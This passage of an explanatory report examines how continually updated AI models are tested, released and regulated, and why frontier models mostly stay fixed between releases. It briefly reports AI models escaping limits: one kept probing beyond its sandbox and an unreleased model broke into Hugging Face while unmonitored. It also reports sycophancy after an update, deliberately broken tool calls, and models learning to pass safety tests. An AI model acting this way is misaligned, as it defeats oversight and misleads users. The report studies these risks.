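That is good evidence that replay works for large changes between major releases, but versions five hours apart will usually differ by much less. If a bad behaviour became 1% more common with each release, it would take 41 releases to become 1.5 times as common, so replay works best when each version is compared with a fixed reference, not just with the version before it. Replay can also miss rare failures. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit for detecting them at one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, it would take about 600,000 replayed messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at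 least one.

### Staged release, rollback and slow tests

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the developer expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model built for long tasks, giving staff access first. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. The company built new tests from these failures before widening access.

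Releasing a new version in stages catches fewer failures when each stage lasts only five hours. Say a coding agent handles a million sessions per five-hour cycle, and a new version deletes important files in one session out of 100,000. If 1% of sessions use that version for one cycle, there is a 90% chance that no deletions occur. After full release, about ten occur in the next cycle. Longer stages would catch more of these failures, but they would slow the training loop and keep most users on older versions, so most of the training data would come from those versions too.

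Rollback has a similar weakness, because somebody first has to notice a problem. If a single bad update caused the problem, the developer can find it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about seven tests for 100 versions. If the model has declined a little with every release, no single update is responsible, and the developer has to go back to the reference.

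Some tests take too long to run on every version of a model that changes this often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports that when it tried to evaluate its models every three months, one round finished three days late and the extra time produced better tests. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A product updated every five hours would go through about 870 versions in six months. Experts can therefore examine an occasional reference checkpoint, while automated tests measure how far later versions have moved from it, although these tests can only check for problems that somebody has thought of.

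### What the law counts as a new version

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers systems that keep learning, mainly in its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

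Article 43 adds an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. For example, software that ranks job applicants might learn from which profiles recruiters open. Its provider might document weekly updates, a minimum accuracy, and a maximum gap between the rates at which men and women reach the shortlist. An update within those limits would not need a new assessment, but adding a personality score probably would require one.

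The same software could reinforce its own bias. If it ranks men higher, recruiters open more men's profiles, and the next update ranks men even higher. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses like hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding assistants and chatbots fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

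Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's life, so frequent small updates don't create new models that each need their own documentation.

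OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these rules. OpenAI updates its risk report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. Every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

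California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could judge each of 100 small updates insubstantial and never report on their combined effect.

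Both laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to help identify which models need the most scrutiny. Wilf-Townsend warns that this measure will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by including the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### When companies retest

The main companies' own safety frameworks are more specific about updates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release and sets conditions for repeating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on a schedule.

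| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| Google DeepMind | New abilities or a material rise in performance that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment |
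| OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | An update that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | The existing report on safeguards |

Google DeepMind compares models with a fixed reference, as a release gate needs to, so small gains add up until they lead to a new assessment. Anthropic does something similar. OpenAI normally exempts fine-tuned versions of a model that was below its "High" danger threshold from a new assessment, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

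These conditions are mostly about models becoming more capable. But the best-documented effect of further training is weaker refusals, which can happen without any gain in ability. By the wording of Google DeepMind's rule, a model that refused half as often but had gained no new abilities wouldn't need another capability assessment. Monitoring after release might detect this, and Anthropic's regular reports cover models' behaviour as well as their abilities. Still, a live-learning product would need a condition that explicitly covers the loss of safeguards.

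The frameworks also depend on the developer's own judgment, which can fail. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company's framework for relying on internal decisions with little external accountability. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release.

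### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve medical device software that will change. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Any other change that would normally need FDA approval still does.

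Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that flags suspicious moles might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras. The plan would specify where the pictures come from, which images will be kept out of training to test the new version, and what share of cancers it must catch. If a retrained version misses the target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

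The regulator therefore approves a procedure and limits on its results, and doesn't have to examine each version. The AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance is based on the same idea. A plan for a live coding agent could fix the reference checkpoint, the largest allowed drop in each safety test score, and the number of deleted files at which updates would stop automatically.

The precedent has limits, because no single test establishes whether a chat assistant gave good advice in the way that a biopsy establishes whether a mole was cancerous. The FDA also recommends that plans cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but live reinforcement learning changes behaviour in ways that its developers don't choose individually. A plan for Composer would probably not have mentioned deliberately broken tool calls or needless questions, because Cursor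 discovered both only after training had produced them. The plan could still help if it required the company to stop and investigate any large unexplained shift, such as a sharp fall in editing.

### Inspections, drift limits and update logs

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that checks before release will become pointless once models learn from millions of work sessions every day. Patel suggests that governments that want to evaluate developers use monthly or quarterly risk inspections instead. Patel also thinks it is too early to lock in safety regulation, since nobody knows what the technology will look like in a few years.

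Periodic inspections suit a model that has no final version, but they can miss changes made in between. On Composer's schedule, there would be 144 releases between monthly inspections. The flattering GPT-4o update was in use for about three days before OpenAI's first fix, so a monthly inspection on a random day would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling in that period. Inspectors would therefore need to examine records and past checkpoints as well as the current version.

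Dropping the pre-release check would also be a mistake while large jumps in ability still come from new models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an upcoming model, after finding preliminary evidence that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. An inspection scheduled for weeks after release would have come too late. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by combining regular reports with an extra analysis for a much more capable model. Outside scrutiny is also becoming more continuous. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

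The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on drift, with a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version that was tested. It doesn't specify how to measure the distance. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $P_0$ and $P_t$ are the probabilities of some behaviour $A$ in the tested and current versions, given the same prompt, then

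$$|P_t(A)-P_0(A)| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

So a limit of 0.02 on $D$ guarantees that no behaviour becomes more than 10 percentage points more likely. A 10-point increase in the chance that the model helps with a weapon is far too much. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 0.1 points would require a limit 10,000 times smaller, which would leave the model little room to learn. The guarantee also holds only for prompts that the developer measures. An average over ordinary conversations would barely change if the model changed completely on one request in 10,000.

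Measuring the mechanism behind a behaviour might work better, and the initiative hopes that such checks could run on every update. Cao and colleagues' results are partly encouraging. They built a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the point where the model is about to answer, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others. At the end of the user's request, it hadn't shrunk at all, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests, so a monitor that checked only that point would have missed the problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give another reason for caution. They tracked an internal pattern linked to refusal, and found that the training method that altered it more also made the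 model comply with fewer harmful requests.

The initiative also proposes update logs, which would record what a model learned from its users. They would help investigators after an accident, for example by letting them trace a new behaviour to the day's data that produced it. But a log can easily record the data and the size of an update without showing how the update changed the model's behaviour, and the data may include private code or conversations that users later want deleted.

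The most demanding proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time and no single approval would last. The main danger, which the initiative itself acknowledges, is that if tests run constantly and their results feed into training, the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A regulator could keep some tests secret and change them often, but it would need skilled staff, permanent access to the company's systems, and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which covers training runs and tests of its strongest models, adds about 20% to the cost of running them.

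Central monitoring would be harder still if every customer had a separate learning copy. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent who gradually teaches a specialised tool to discriminate illegally by using it. The agent didn't intend the change, the software company adapted the model for insurers, and the original developer took effective precautions against discrimination, so it isn't obvious who should be liable. Checking each copy could also mean watching what each customer does with it. Cursor's loop is simpler in this respect because the company itself trains and releases every version.

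## Why frontier language models mostly stay fixed between releases

No large general assistant is known to learn separately from each customer, as Wilf-Townsend's imagined insurance tool does, or even to update one shared model within hours from its users' reactions. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers in early 2026 normally train a model in large chunks before release, then freeze its weights. Telling a chatbot it did a good job may add the conversation to a later training run, but it doesn't change the model in use.

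The developers' own rules are consistent with models mostly staying fixed between releases, though some promise more stability than others. Anthropic gives changed weights a new model ID. OpenAI has been looser with ChatGPT. It kept the GPT-4o name through five major updates in about a year, though each update was a separate release. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini on its Vertex AI platform by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The customer decides when to do this, so Gemini itself isn't learning from its users.

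### Grok's weekly learning

The boldest claim that a frontier model changes between releases is about Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Grok 4.20 entered public beta on February 17, 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting data and learning from it.

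Neither account explains what data the system takes from users, or whether their reactions change the weights. The weekly improvements could come from training on those reactions, but they could also come from engineers fixing faults that users report, or from xAI releasing successive checkpoints of an ordinary training run. Beta 2, released two weeks after the launch, looks like engineers' work because it made five targeted improvements, including fixes for what xAI called "capability hallucination", and training on users' reactions doesn't let a developer choose changes one at a time. The public evidence shows that releases were frequent, but not whether such training played any part in them.

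Later Grok models followed the usual sequence. SpaceXAI's August announcement of Grok 4.6 describes a long run of extra training on selected data, followed by imitation of example answers written by Grok 4.5, then reinforcement learning on agent tasks. In November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished its first stage of training and moved on to reinforcement learning, with a limited release to follow.

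Musk's plans also suggest that Grok won't learn continuously. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that he intends to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, so SpaceXAI would have to use stored data to teach it anything the old model had learned from live users.

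### The candidate explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on versions and user data, but they don't present those rules as their reasons for keeping weights fixed. Most explanations come from outsiders or from inference. A good explanation should also account for why Cursor, which faced many of the same obstacles, still built a live training loop.

| Explanation | Have developers stated it? | Does it separate Cursor from general assistants? |
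|---|---|---|
| Users' tasks are too varied | No, outsiders argue it | Yes, especially for Tab |
| Verdicts are rare, late or out of sight | Partly, in published results | Yes |
| Simulated practice teaches more | Partly, in accounts of training | No, since coding is easy to simulate |
| Batch training gets most of the benefit | No | No |
| Contracts and privacy limit the data | The limits, but not as a reason for fixed weights | Only partly |
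| Customers need stable behaviour | Anthropic's naming rule implies it | Yes, for models sold to other developers |
| Separate weights cost too much to serve | No | No, since Cursor's users share one model |
| Updates could damage safety or skills | Partly, in rules for releases | Only partly |

### One question asked millions of times

Dwarkesh Patel argues that frontier models mostly stay fixed between releases because they need far more examples than people do to learn. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that every successful product with online learning has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. Cursor Tab, for example, handles 400 million requests a day, and for each one it has to predict which edit the programmer will accept. A new employee can learn a lot from a single working session, but the session contains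 too little data to change a large model's weights usefully.

When users make many kinds of request, ratings for each kind accumulate slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chat assistant answers a billion messages a day and gets ratings on 0.1% of them, the rate at which Meta's users left hearts. If those million ratings divide evenly among 10,000 kinds of request, each kind gets 100 a day. Telling a 55% approval rate from a 50% one takes about 1,600 ratings for each version of the model, which is 16 days' worth. Tab, by contrast, has tens of millions of requests available for every two-hour step, all of the same kind.

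Patel's claim is too strong if it is applied to all online learning. ByteDance's Monolith can learn something different about each user within minutes because it stores what it learns about a person in one short list of numbers, while all users share the network that interprets the lists. Composer doesn't fit the claim neatly either, since its users' requests range from one-line fixes to new features, although all of them are for programming.

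The calculation also treats each kind of request as a separate problem, but the same weights handle all of them. If users dislike long-winded recipes, training on their reactions will probably shorten legal answers too. This makes live learning from chat feasible, because the model can pool sparse reactions from thousands of tasks. But it will also pick up tone faster than competence, since warmth and agreement can please people on any subject, while what makes a recipe correct has little to do with what makes a legal answer correct. Meta's models trained on heart reactions, with their exclamation marks and goodbyes, fit this pattern.

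### Where the outcome shows up

Users of chat products rarely rate responses, and many of the ratings they do give come before they can tell whether the response was good. Coding agents have the same problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, calls thumbs ratings "incredibly noisy" and describes programmers who accept whatever an agent writes, then discover five commits (saved sets of changes) later that it broke everything. Trajectory sells tools for learning from user interactions, so it has an interest in finding better signals. It looks for corrective behaviour such as edits, undos and retries.

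Cursor can see that behaviour because the code stays in its editor, so it can check whether an edit survived without asking the user. When ChatGPT suggests how to handle a difficult conversation with a landlord, the conversation happens somewhere else. The user may come back and describe it, but the company usually never finds out how it went. This explains the difference between Cursor and general assistants better than a shortage of ratings alone, because a company can get more ratings by asking for them but can't add a button that lets it see the outcome.

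It also suggests that live learning might spread first to products that have a narrower range of tasks than a chatbot and can track what happens after they respond. A customer-service product can record whether the customer calls again, and a spreadsheet assistant can check whether the formula is still there an hour later. Both signals would still have the problem that Cursor had with edits, since a customer may stop calling because they have given up.

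### Practising on copies

Frontier developers can also train their models on simulated tasks, which gives them far more control. They can have thousands of copies of a model attempt the same task and compare the results. Patel argues that this repeatability is as important as being able to check the answer. In coding, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase with the same missing feature. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to use its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build imitation websites, but so far that has taken a lot of labour.

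The success of simulation explains why a laboratory might invest in it first. It doesn't explain why Cursor was the exception, because programming is among the easiest kinds of work to simulate. Cursor had excellent simulated tasks but still wanted live data because it couldn't simulate the programmer.

Experience from real use looks most valuable for tasks like starting a business or winning a court case, which have no good simulation. But online reinforcement learning would also work badly for these tasks, because results take months or years and nobody can rerun a case with one decision changed to see what made the difference.

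Some researchers worry that simulation will leave a lasting gap between training and real use. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still fall short in real use, and continual learning remains unsolved. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

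### What waiting costs

If user data is nearly as useful a few months later, a developer has little reason to build a system that quickly updates the model from it. Results from code completion support this view. Dong and colleagues at Tencent trained their Echo model on a fixed set of programmers' own code. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of its suggestions, compared with 25.0% for the model without this training, and the share of code that came from the model rose from 36.1% to 40.6%. The paper doesn't report random assignment of users, so other differences may have contributed, but the gain appeared in every major programming language. In a separate offline test on Python, scores improved as the training data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with no clear levelling off.

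All of that came from batch training. GitHub also matched the pattern of Tab's headline results with ordinary releases. Faster updates help more when the right answer changes quickly. The click rate of Microsoft's news recommender fell by more than a quarter after one day without updates, because the previous day's stories were stale. Python and good advice about a sore knee don't change overnight, and an assistant can get today's news from a web search without changing its weights.

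The remaining advantage of a fast loop is that the model learns from reactions to its own current mistakes. Kuaishou's experiments suggest that this helps recommenders, and Cursor considers it important for Composer. Neither company has compared hourly, weekly and quarterly updates of a language model on live users, so how much it would help an assistant is unknown. Batch training is a plausible reason for frontier developers not to hurry, but Cursor has the same reason to wait and still updates Composer frequently.

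### Contracts and customers' expectations

Developers can't train on all the data they process. OpenAI excludes business data from training by default, and that data probably contains much of the most valuable material, such as long professional tasks with a clear result. Karanam acknowledges that many companies have agreements with their customers that make it hard to learn from interactions. Trajectory partly addresses this by measuring the general features of customer data, generating artificial examples, and checking that they resemble the originals, without training on the originals themselves.

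A fast training loop adds to the privacy problem because the developer has less time to remove names, passwords and private code before training. If a user later asks the company to delete a conversation, dozens of model versions may already have learned from it. Even with these limits, a company could still use large numbers of consumer chats, so privacy better explains the absence of live learning in business products than in ChatGPT.

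Stability matters most to businesses that build on someone else's model. For example, a company might use a model to extract amounts from invoices, and test its instructions on 500 documents. If the supplier changes the weights every five hours, the test results will soon be for a model the company no longer uses. An update that makes the model friendlier in conversation might also make it add a sentence before the amount, which would break the program that reads the output. Anthropic's fixed model IDs prevent weight changes from causing this kind of failure.

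Cursor has more freedom to update its model because it also controls the software around it. It released live-trained versions of Composer through Auto, a setting that already lets Cursor choose the model. OpenAI could likewise keep fixed versions for API customers and train on live use only in the ChatGPT app. The need for stability is therefore a good explanation for keeping models fixed when they are sold to developers, but a much weaker one for consumer chat.

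### The cost of a model for each customer

Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions* describes a further obstacle for models that learn separately from each customer. To produce a token, the hardware must read the relevant weights from memory. When thousands of people use the same weights, one reading serves many of them. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 responses at once. With a private set of weights, each reading would serve only one person, who might need over 100 times as much computing per response.

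A large company whose employees and agents generate thousands of simultaneous requests could afford its own full copy of the model. Individuals could use adapters. According to Transformer, one adapter takes only about as much memory as a short iPhone video, so a provider can keep many of them alongside one shared model. Adapters suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

The cost of serving separate weights to each user helps explain why assistants store information about individual users in notes instead of weights. It doesn't explain why their shared weights stay fixed for months, because in a shared loop like Cursor's, every user gets the same update.

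### Forgetting and safety

Training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports that this still affects modern language models, and that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make a model lose some of its original training. Developers reduce the problem by mixing old training material with the new. Cursor frequently updated all of Composer's weights without an obvious collapse, but Composer only had to stay good at programming. A general assistant has to stay good at many more subjects, and a decline in Portuguese or chemistry could go unnoticed if few recent conversations involved either.

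Transformer also suggests that bad actors could easily make a constantly updated model racist. Tay is the usual example, though its worst messages mostly came from repeating users' words. The experiments on planted falsehoods found that votes can do damage too. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once a model keeps learning.

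These dangers are real, and OpenAI saw with its GPT-4o update that training on users' approval can make a model flatter them. But safety only partly explains why general chatbots are updated less often than Cursor's model. A coding agent that can delete files and expose passwords isn't obviously safer to update every five hours than a chatbot. Programmers do have tests and error messages to help them spot failures, while a person whom a chatbot is flattering may not notice. A general assistant's mistakes also reach many people who never chose to try an experimental product.

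### Learning from replies instead of ratings

If the main obstacle is that each task yields too little feedback, methods that learn more from each conversation would reduce it. Several papers from 2026 use what people write after a bad answer, which contains far more information than a thumbs-down. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during that year.

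One example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, from March, shows how this works. A user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The training system then shows the same model the original question together with the complaint, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of its old answer. The score for the $i$-th token is

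$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability given the conversation and the answer so far, and $q_i$ is its probability when the model also sees the complaint. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 50% to 1%, that token scores −3.9, and training discourages it strongly. If it raises the probability of "YES" from 60% to 70%, that token scores +0.15. A thumbs-down would have penalised both. When the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model barely changes.

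The researchers trained models on 14,000 of the logged WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. The curated conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that contained signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for revision.

| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
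| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them shrink or disappear without curation. But learning from the follow-ups raised a smaller Qwen model's helpfulness score from 37.9 to 46.1, while training it to imitate the logged answers cut the score to 18.9.

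The same paper tested adaptation to individuals with simulated users. For one who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. It matched, and sometimes beat, a model with the user's preferences in its prompt. The model also learns from follow-ups it should ignore. If someone answers a refusal with "stop lecturing and tell me", the model assigns compliance a higher probability given that reply, and training pushes it to comply. The paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful corrections from hostile ones.

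OpenClaw-RL scores each answer from the user's next message and also trains on any correction that message contains. A judge model condenses the correction into a hint, for example, that the assistant should have checked the file first. Training then moves the model towards the output probabilities it would have had if given the hint. Cursor used a similar method to correct Composer 2.5's mistaken tool calls.

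Wang and colleagues tested this with a language model playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework without giveaway formatting such as bold text, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions it took before the model's first reply satisfied a simulated user three times in a row. They compared the method with Mem0 and Cognee, two tools that store notes without changing the model's weights.

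| Average sessions needed | One system for all three users | A separate system for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than taking notes when the three users trained one model together, but it had no meaningful advantage when each user had a separate model. This slightly supports Patel's argument that today's methods work best on lessons many users share. The preferences were also so simple that a short program could check them, and one sentence in a settings menu would have satisfied each user immediately.

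Online Experiential Learning builds a model's own written lessons into its weights. Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested it on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion weights and got no rules, only text describing what each move did. Performance rose as the written lessons accumulated, then levelled off because the lessons took up more and more of the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. Training on the lessons raised performance further and freed the space for new ones. By the third round, one model needed about 70% as much text to make a move.

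None of these experiments had real people react to the model that was learning. The methods make better use of each reply, but a live test would also have to deal with people who change how they write once the assistant changes and people who leave without explaining what went wrong.

### Could a longer memory make this unnecessary?

Some researchers think frequent weight updates are a distraction. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

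The argument for this view is that models learn quickly from text in their context window. A model that reads one correction there can apply it in its next answer, whereas weight updates need many examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could already hold about two million tokens, roughly 25 novels. Patel, presenting the optimists' argument, suggests that if an employee takes six months to become useful, those six months of experience could go into the context window. The developer wouldn't have to approve a new release for each lesson, and could delete bad lessons.

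Patel's answer is partly about storage. Meta's Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token it reads, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. If an agent worked through a million tokens on each of 125 working days, its record would reach 40 terabytes. Training compresses text much more. Llama 3's weights amount to 0.075 bits for each token it trained on, about 35 million times less than the working data it keeps per token. Newer designs store context in less space, and Patel doesn't consider this part of the problem insoluble. But compression requires deciding what to keep, which is a large part of learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told Patel that a model can perform worse when it serves longer contexts than it trained on.

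Patel also doubts that notes can convey a skill, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a line of students who each try it once and leave written advice for the next. No amount of advice would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The comparison is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, but much of what an assistant needs to know at work is easy to write down, such as which manager approves expenses or that the team never releases software on a Friday.

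Karanam proposes keeping some lessons in the model's context and training others into its weights. If a stock exchange has delisted a company, that fact belongs in the context, where someone can correct it. So does one user's dislike of a particular tool. If the model keeps calling a tool incorrectly for everyone, the fix belongs in the weights. By this rule, most of what an assistant learns about one person would never need a weight update. The lessons that do need one apply to many users and could often wait for the next ordinary release.

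Google's researchers have tried designs between the two. Their Titans system has a large core that stays frozen and a small memory module whose weights change when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models are "probably just" forgetting a little less.

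### The pressure to use what users reveal

Even if a live loop isn't necessary, ignoring data from real use means losing information about which tasks people bring, how their organisations work and where the model fails. Patel says that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and argues that almost none of this work makes the model better. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who studies one case after another and is never allowed to take an internship.

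Competition could add to the pressure. If models improve mainly through use, the company with the most users gets the most experience, so its model improves fastest and attracts more users. Tencent's engineers predict the same for their own product. A company would also lose more by holding a model back. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. Under live learning, that gap would mean four months without experience from public use, so companies would have a reason to shorten the period in which staff can find problems before the public does.

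Customers would also find it harder to leave. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. If the agent had spent months learning how a business works, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. Patel expects businesses to resist this, and AI companies to respond by offering discounts to those that allow training on their sessions or withholding their best models from those that refuse. Such terms could weaken the contractual limits that now keep business data out of training.

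These predictions assume that more user reactions make a better model. That is reasonable for code, where Tencent's results kept improving with more data, but less safe for chat, where having more users may only give a company more precise information about what flatters people.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor brought a frontier developer together with the company that had built the best-known live loop. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that SpaceX had exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and expected to complete the deal in the third quarter. In early July, Axios' *Scoop* described the acquisition as done, while Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The price is weak evidence of what user data is worth, because SpaceX was also buying a popular product and the team behind it.

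The companies used the data before the deal was expected to close. Grok 4.5, released on July 8, was the first Grok model trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Musk said that its developers had added Cursor data to a base model with 1.5 trillion weights. At launch, SpaceXAI did not publish a model card, the usual document on a model's training and safety, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*.

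Grok's size alone doesn't seem to rule out updating it frequently from live use. Composer 2, which Cursor was updating every few hours in the spring, had about a trillion weights, only a third fewer than Grok 4.5's base model. SpaceXAI has the model, the editor and engineers who have built such a system before, so it avoids several obstacles that other frontier developers face. According to its public accounts of Grok so far, however, it has used the activity of Cursor's users to develop the next numbered release.
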